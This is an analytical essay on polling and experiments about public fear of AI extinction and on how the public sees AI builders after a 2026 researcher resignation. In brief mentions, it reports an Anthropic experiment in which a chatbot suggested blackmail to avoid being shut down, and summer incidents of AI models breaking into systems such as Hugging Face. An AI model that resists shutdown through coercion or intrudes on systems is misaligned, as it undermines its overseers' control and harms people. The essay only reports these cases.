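Two of the most influential donors to AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but worries that many are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If Kokotajlo is right, the conflict of interest makes campaigners too gentle, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

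Payment affects what viewers hear and how often, but not whether AI could kill everyone. Someone who sees ten sponsored videos therefore shouldn't count them as ten independent opinions. Creators have a reason to exaggerate even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He found a detail in the company's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views.

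Presenters don't always share their sponsors' views. ControlAI paid for an episode of Hank Green's science channel *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. Green says he takes the warnings seriously, but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

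## What is known of the effect on public opinion about AI risk

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but there is little evidence that the portrayal of its builders persuaded them. Two pollsters asked the same question before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, and the answers barely changed. In experiments, frightening articles and talks have changed people's views of AI within a single session, but the researchers didn't test the effect of hearing that the builders expect disaster.

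### Why 53% and 63% are not a trend

In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a Politico poll eleven months later, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. The ten-point difference doesn't show that concern rose, or that Coxon's resignation the week before the second poll raised it, because the polls asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might well call it a moderate risk but probably wouldn't call it likely.

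The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63%: 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting all three answers gives an apparent rise of 10 points from the earlier 53%. If "significant" is the closest match for "likely", only the first two answers count, which gives 37%, a fall of 16 points.

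Futurism covered the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). "Now" implies a change, which a single poll can't show, and people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified.

Two more polls from 2026 show how much the wording matters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*. The second poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published three weeks after the resignation.

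| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| *The Argument*, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

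The differences between these results are much more likely to come from wording than from a real trend, in which fear would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled over the summer. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to predict extinction. People can also be very concerned about something they think improbable, as a parent might be about a 1% chance that a child has a fatal disease.

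In *The Argument*'s poll, expecting AI to end humanity also seems to have made almost no difference to how important voters considered the issue. AI was among the top two issues for 6% of voters, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. These rounded figures imply that about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives.

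### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Polls on the pace of AI development agree more closely. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew the sample from a panel designed to represent the American population.

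In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) also reports that 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than keeping a lead over other countries.

The share of people who want AI development to stop depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have preferred a slowdown to a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a poll from the same month, concludes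 that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

People can want AI to slow down for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job, and imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. A poll question about pace can't separate these two fears, because either could lead someone to answer "too fast".

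A majority nearly as large also existed before September. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. The later figure of 64% comes from a different pollster, which worded the question slightly differently, so the five-point difference may not be a real rise.

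### The same question before and after the resignation

A pollster has to ask the same question at least twice to show that opinion changed. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans about AI's impact on society since March 2026. The share who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest so far. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which was "little changed" from its poll of 30 March. The summer's break-ins by AI models and the resignation both happened between those two polls, so neither seems to have had much effect on that answer.

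These results are evidence that the public did not turn against AI in a large, general way after Coxon resigned. They are much weaker evidence about views on extinction risk, because neither question mentions extinction. A person could become afraid that AI will kill everyone by 2040 and still find it useful for everyday tasks.

YouGov has a better question for this purpose. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, as YouGov (2023) records, and YouGov (2025) gives two later results:

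| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a late 2024 survey with nearly identical wording found 36%. Concern therefore appears to have fallen and then risen again to slightly below its starting level. The extinction statement, the airplane comparison and lists of p(doom) scores all circulated during those two years, so if they made people more afraid, something else offset the effect.

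The first figure might be slightly high, because the question before it in that poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". But YouGov changed the question in a second poll later that month and got much the same result.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. A comparison of 2023 with 2026 can't show how much of the rise came after 8 September. But the difference between the two groups makes it unlikely that the builders' warnings alone caused the rise. Conservatives presumably heard the warnings too, but they also heard Donald Trump play down the danger. Liberals may have become more willing to believe the worst of an industry that the president was defending.

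Other polls from that September also show a gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

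In the longest survey series, worry about AI rose most between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% to 52% in that period, and was still 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

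Those eight months included the first mass use of ChatGPT, the talk that spread the 10% slogan and the extinction statement. Any of them could have contributed, and the survey series can't separate their effects. The portrayal kept spreading for another three years, but overall concern did not change. Pew Research Center found that concern has kept rising only among adults under 30.

British polls from 2023 give a similar reason for doubt. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* appeared in the week of an international summit on AI safety, when the press was full of warnings about the end of humanity. Only 18% of Britons said they first thought of risks to human survival when AI came up, while 50% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures were about the same as when YouGov asked earlier that year. By September 2026, after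 Coxon's resignation, YouGov was reporting that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but that worry could again be about jobs.

### Jobs, electricity and data centers

Americans have many reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to extinction, and several were growing before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to cut the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. YouGov (2026) found an equivalent figure of 63% in February, with no significant change since the previous September.

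People worry less about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 28% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Another 30% weren't working, so about 40% of those with a job were worried.

Fear for jobs doesn't simply turn into fear of extinction, however, since the two have moved in opposite directions. YouGov found in June 2025 that concern about the end of the human race had risen, but by then the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

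A poll that RealClearPolling reported in February 2026 asked people for their biggest concern as AI improves. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by the risk of blackouts with 24% and job losses with 21%. That leaves at most 26% for all other concerns, including extinction.

A poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Its title, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats*, could mislead, because the poll compared AI with other polluting industries, not with other dangers of AI.

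Data centers bring these complaints together because they stand in particular towns, make noise and use a great deal of power. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers featured prominently in major political races before the November 2026 elections. This may explain why Coxon's warning found such a receptive audience, since people who already resent a nearby data center and the company that owns it need little persuading that the company is reckless in other ways.

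Worry about AI could also cause opposition to data centers. If Jasmine Sun is right that people protest against data centers because they have no other way to influence AI, some of those who complain about noise at a planning meeting may really be afraid of the technology, and object to the building because a council can refuse it a permit. Opposition to data centers would then be only partly a rival explanation for worry about AI.

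The summer's incidents are another possible explanation, since they bear directly on whether people can control AI. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, so the Reuters/Ipsos figure for August probably already includes some of any alarm the news caused. But the September polls also followed other events. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman had endorsed the idea. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies asking for slower development and more oversight. Many people therefore heard in the same week that AI builders were frightened and that they wanted to slow down, which is less damning than the portrayal of them as knowingly risking extinction.

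Several other worries were much more common than extinction. In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation, 83% for personal privacy and 79% for children's development. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents that act by themselves.

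Concerns about jobs, electricity bills and noise can explain why people think badly of AI and want it to slow down. But they give no reason to expect extinction, so they can't directly explain why 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. To believe that, people need to have heard an argument, a film plot or a warning, and AI builders have been among the most prominent people giving such warnings.

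### What experiments have found

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI as though it were human changes how people see it. The researchers recruited American participants online between January and May 2026 and surveyed them before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Where one version of the text said that nobody understands how the models "think", for instance, another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

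In a fifth group, 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers added this "doomsday" group to check whether reading could change anyone's opinion in one session.

After reading, the group took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for societal impact, which is overwhelming evidence, and about 37 for safety testing. A small change can produce a very large Bayes factor if nearly everybody shares it, so these figures don't measure how much views changed.

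The result on losing control of AI, the subject closest to extinction, was inconclusive. The articles may have had no effect, or 97 people may have been too few to detect one. The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to AI's developers, but the scenarios included everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours. People who blame the restaurant for that error could still blame the developer for human extinction.

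Another weakness of the doomsday result is that Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers before and after reading, rather than comparing its change with that of people who read neutral articles. Participants who have just read three frightening articles can guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order, so part of the drop in confidence could come from the second set of questions. The researchers asked the same societal-impact question both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

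In the main comparison, human-like language made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. If that also holds for memes, the claim that builders expect extinction should matter more than how vividly it is phrased. But the finding may not apply to memes, because eight pages of explanation are very different from a joke that takes three seconds to read.

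*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

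The survey reused the 2023 researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment, but people were told to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. They answered by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average answer, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, but it can only move in whole ranges. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher range afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

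Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be due to chance. The pattern among newcomers suggests that hearing about the risk for the first time affects people's views more than hearing about it again. That would fit the Pew series, in which concern rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off.

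This was a very unusual audience. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are already interested in the subject, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection and the social pressure to give a higher answer after the talk. There was also no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. If the half of the audience who weren't matched didn't change their estimates, the average effect on everybody in the room was about 3 points.

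Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a much larger test, published in *PNAS* in 2025. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias and misinformation. It also fits polls in which large majorities worry about present harms and many of the same people worry about extinction.

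### Testing the builders' own warning

None of these experiments isolates the effect of portraying AI builders as knowingly risking human extinction. The doomsday group read about the dangers of AI, the Harvard audience heard a critic who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Hoes and Gilardi compared different topics. To measure that effect, researchers would need to keep the warning the same and change only who gives it and what that person does next.

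One way would be to assign people at random to read one of four short articles:

| Group | Article |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How AI models work, with no warning |
| Outside scientists | University scientists who don't build AI say there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone |
| Builders | The same warning, word for word, from researchers at a company that builds AI |
| Builders who carry on | The builders' article, with a sentence saying that they are continuing the work |

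Afterwards, everyone would estimate the chance of extinction and say whether AI development should slow down. The gap between "neutral" and "outside scientists" would measure the effect of the message that AI may kill us. The gap between "outside scientists" and "builders" would measure the added effect of the scientists being builders, provided that the articles gave both sets of scientists equally impressive careers. The gap between "builders" and the last group would measure the effect of adding that they build it anyway.

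The results could go either way. A builder's warning might be more convincing than an outsider's, because builders know the systems well and seem to be speaking against their own interests. It might also be less convincing, since 26% of people in the Politico poll regarded such warnings as marketing. Learning that the builders are continuing their work could make readers angrier but less afraid, if they conclude that anyone who really expected extinction would stop. The researchers should therefore also ask whether readers think the speaker is sincere. Otherwise, opposite effects on trusting and suspicious readers could cancel out and look like no effect.

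The experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a slowdown between two groups at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that about half of one group supports a slowdown. With groups of 97, the size of the doomsday group, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. They should also question everyone again a few weeks later, because an effect that disappears within days can't change public opinion much.

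Even in a large experiment run after September 2026, many people in the neutral group would already know that some AI builders fear extinction. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of a reminder, which is probably smaller than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

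## How the public sees the people who build AI

Americans trust scientists who study AI much less than they trust other scientists, and about three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Much of this distrust predates Coxon's resignation. The surveys included no question about whether people think AI's builders expect it to kill everyone, so they can't show whether that portrayal causes the distrust.

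### AI scientists compared with other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements, taken from surveys of a panel chosen to represent American adults. The panel rated climate scientists in November 2023, and both AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each time, between 1,500 and 1,750 people answered 13 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about the scientists' credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, correction of mistakes and benefit to others.

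A higher score is always more favourable. A low score for unintended consequences therefore means that people think the scientists' work causes a lot of them. The first three rows below make up the measure of prudence:

| Average score | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
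| Feeling superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, and that score had hardly changed from 2.26 a year earlier. They trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on this item, but by 0.59 on trustworthiness and 0.54 on benefit to "people like me". Walter and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that unintended consequences drove the negative view of AI scientists.

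In early 2024, 59% of respondents agreed that AI scientists' work "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", and 9% disagreed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists' credibility slips* (2024). The center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) records that only 35% agreed with the same statement about science in general that February. Respondents were also less likely to call AI scientists trustworthy (28%) than scientists in general (59%). When asked whether AI scientists shared their values, 15% agreed, 35% disagreed and about half did neither.

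These results fit the portrayal less well than they seem to. "Unintended" is nearly the opposite of "knowingly", and people who think AI scientists are well-meaning but careless would give them a terrible score on that question. The questions about cutting corners and feeling superior are closest to motive, and on those AI scientists did almost as well as scientists in general, though clearly worse than climate scientists had done in 2023. In early 2025, Americans apparently thought AI scientists were only slightly more ambitious and arrogant than scientists in general, but expected much more trouble from what they made.

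The question about cutting corners has its own limits, because it is about scientists doing so "to get grants and publish", a motive that applies mainly to academics. Coxon feared that a company would cut corners to stay ahead of its competitors. The survey's phrase "scientists studying AI" also suggests university researchers more than people training models at OpenAI.

Media habits and political ideology together explained only about 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38% for scientists in general. If the portrayal had shaped these ratings, people who follow different news outlets might have differed more in how they rated AI scientists. This is weak evidence against a large effect from any particular set of outlets, but it can't rule out an effect from a message that reached everybody.

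People can also expect harm from a technology without condemning those who create it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, but only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. At least 43% therefore expected harm but didn't agree that creating AI is wrong. They might be less forgiving if they believed that the harm would be human extinction and that AI's creators had foreseen it.

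### Trust in leaders, companies and researchers

Polls about "the people behind AI" can refer to executives, companies or researchers, and the results differ a great deal.

The public trusts company leaders least. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Two months later, 33% told Pew Research Center that they had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for the other groups in the survey (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). Only 4% had a great deal of confidence (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026).

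Both polls came after Coxon's resignation, but neither alone can show that trust had fallen. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) had already reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. Americans also distrust business leaders in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February 2025 survey, 30% trusted them at least a moderate amount. The 33% for technology leaders may therefore reflect attitudes to business leaders more than attitudes to AI, though the wording differs too much for a close comparison.

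Scientists have a much better reputation than technology companies. Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. A researcher at a frontier lab is both a scientist and an employee of a technology company, so the public could see them as either. The portrayal of AI builders as knowingly risking human extinction encourages people to see these researchers as company employees.

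Another problem with polls about named executives is that many people haven't heard of them. In August 2026, CNBC asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65% said no for every leader, TechSpot reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him, followed by Altman with 31%. Amodei, who warns about AI more often than most executives, was distrusted by more than two-thirds, according to Common Dreams.

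Amodei's poor result may partly reflect the fact that half of American adults didn't know who he was in April 2026 (Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026)). Suppose half the people in a poll have never heard of an executive and say they don't trust him, while 60% of the others do trust him. His score would be 30%, even though most people who know of him trust him.

Results differ when people can say that they don't know someone. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 12% of adults had a favourable view of Amodei and 13% an unfavourable one. For Altman the figures were 18% and 28%, and 31% didn't know him. Among people with an opinion either way, about 48% liked Amodei and 39% liked Altman. Some executives are unpopular for reasons that have little to do with AI. In February 2025, 54% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Musk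 and two-thirds had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg (Sakla's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025)), but most people know them for cars, rockets, politics and social networks.

Companies can have a better reputation than their leaders. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among America's 100 most visible companies. The Harris Poll, which produced the ranking, surveyed 18,523 people that February and March but let them rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. The people who rated Anthropic therefore probably included many who used its products and few who had only heard frightening things about it. Quinnipiac, by contrast, asked all its respondents about "leaders of AI companies".

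Opinions of the companies have also become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. But Dror Walter had said of the research on AI scientists that "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points on AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general. Both findings can be right, since a voter might associate OpenAI, but not a computer scientist at the local university, with the president.

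Pollsters have asked the public least about researchers at AI companies, the group that matters most to the portrayal. The Annenberg questions about AI scientists come closest, but they don't distinguish a researcher at Anthropic from one who trains software to read X-rays.

### How a judgement could spread to the whole profession

Most people don't know an AI researcher whose behaviour could correct what they read. Americans usually learn about scientists from news reports, films and television, and many can't name a living scientist, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. A few memorable people can therefore shape how the public sees the whole profession.

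The image also builds on an old stereotype. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by how warm and competent a group appears, and people tend to see scientists as competent but cold. *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* describes a common perception that scientists value "knowledge over morality". A story about brilliant engineers who keep working on something that might kill everyone fits this stereotype so well that readers may not ask how many engineers it is true of.

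In the London survey, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but news selection can make that worry seem more common. Suppose reporters interview eight researchers because of what they have to say about extinction, and a reader comes across those eight and only two others in the news that year. The reader could sensibly conclude that most AI researchers think about little else.

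Newport's reaction to the posts by Hubinger and Marks shows part of this process. He calls the two Anthropic employees "representatives" of the company and goes on to condemn both Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither man works for OpenAI. But he doesn't condemn computer scientists in general. He counts himself among the many "without formal connections to Silicon Valley", who in his account have nothing to do with it. Some of his readers were less careful and wrote about "AI developers" as a single group, while another blamed "a small group of people".

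The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate public debate, which has badly distorted the picture. They describe AI researchers as "much more 'normal'" than public representations suggest, meaning that most treat AI as an ordinary technology and worry more about how people use it than about a superintelligence. Two-thirds of the researchers also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, which suggests they are not indifferent to catastrophe.

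The survey supports the claim about researchers well, but gives much less support to the claim about public representations, because the team didn't measure how the public sees AI researchers. The suggestion that current debate "may be contributing to public alienation" is a plausible guess. Researchers may be poor judges of their image. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a small pilot study, researchers who used AI to study health thought that the public heard either wild enthusiasm or tales of imminent danger. An analysis of news articles found an overwhelmingly optimistic tone and far fewer tales of imminent danger than the researchers supposed.

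The London team's argument also doesn't rebut the portrayal of frontier labs, since a few hundred people at three or four companies could be knowingly risking human extinction even if most AI researchers are ordinary.

There is little direct evidence that judgements spread in this way. People may rate AI scientists poorly because they blame the profession for its most famous members, but they may also do so because they dislike chatbots. Distrust of AI scientists also does not seem to have spread to science as a whole. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 55% of Americans considered scientists in general trustworthy in February 2024, and the same share did in February 2026. Researchers could test the idea directly by showing people Hubinger's post and then asking them to rate Anthropic's staff, AI researchers at universities and scientists in other fields. If ratings of the university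 researchers fell too, the judgement would have spread.

### Whether candour earns trust

A frank warning could also improve the reputation of the person who gives it. Suppose a nurse tells a newspaper that her hospital has no plan for preventing a deadly infection. Readers will probably think better of the nurse, who has risked her job to say so, and worse of the hospital. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence could have the same effects.

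The comparison gets harder when the nurse keeps her job, the hospital's director says he mostly agrees with her, and the hospital goes on admitting patients. Some readers will credit the hospital for letting her speak. Others will decide that she can't be very worried, or that her warning is just publicity. A quarter of the people in Politico's September poll took the AI warnings for marketing. Amodei's explanation for such suspicion is that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". If he is right, even a candid warning from an AI company may strike people as another trick.

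*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes earlier evidence that climate scientists can argue for policies without losing credibility with the public, though scientists often fear they will. This is particularly true when the policy is as widely accepted as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Some more contentious proposals did damage credibility. By this reasoning, a call for safety testing, which 86% of Americans support even if it slows development, should damage an AI researcher's credibility less than a call to ban superintelligence.

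But climate scientists warn about emissions that come mostly from other people. A better comparison for Hubinger would be an oil company's geologist who says that oil is ruining the climate but keeps looking for more. Research on climate scientists also leaves out much of what made the Anthropic posts striking. *Narratives of hope and concern?* notes that little is known about how scientists' credibility changes when they express their own feelings about the danger, and "we really do earnestly believe" is a statement of that kind.

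The polls on AI companies give mixed evidence on whether candour about risk helps their reputations. Anthropic's high place in the reputation ranking shows that several years of warnings from its chief executive hadn't ruined its name among people who knew the company. Amodei also had a better ratio of admirers to critics than Altman, as one would expect if candour helped, but he is much less famous, and fame attracts critics. In the CNBC poll of young adults, he did no better than Altman. All three surveys took place before September 2026, when the warnings became much more specific about what Anthropic couldn't do.

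An experiment could settle much of this by telling half its readers that the speaker had resigned and the other half that the speaker had stayed, then asking how much they trust the speaker and, separately, the speaker's employer. Coxon and Hubinger said much the same thing about the danger, so the difference between the two groups would show how much credibility a person gains by resigning.

### A public statement, a boycott call and an attack

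The clearest documented consequence of this portrayal has been for one company, Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The accusation applies the portrayal's claims about belief and conduct to a single company. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to unilateral pauses. They reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

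The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. People who want AI to advance faster signed alongside safety researchers, so a signature doesn't show that somebody fears extinction. Enthusiasts for AI could sign because they thought Anthropic's warnings were hypocritical, and safety researchers because they thought the warnings were true. The statement didn't condemn AI researchers as a group, since some of the signatories were AI researchers themselves. It targeted Anthropic, whose staff had spoken most openly about the danger. If they had kept quiet, critics would have had less to quote, so other companies have a reason to discourage candour.

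Newport reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar appeal to customers, calling for a boycott of consumer products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Newport calls the boycott "a good start" and suggests that Congress should act next. A boycott would affect everyone at both companies, including safety researchers and people who have never thought about extinction.

The most serious incident was the attack on Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of people who warn of doom, but OpenAI has a political quarrel with those people, and evidence of an attacker's motive has to come from police or court records rather than an executive's opinion. Even proof that an attacker feared extinction wouldn't show who caused the fear, because campaigners, journalists, researchers and Altman have all said in public that AI might end the world.
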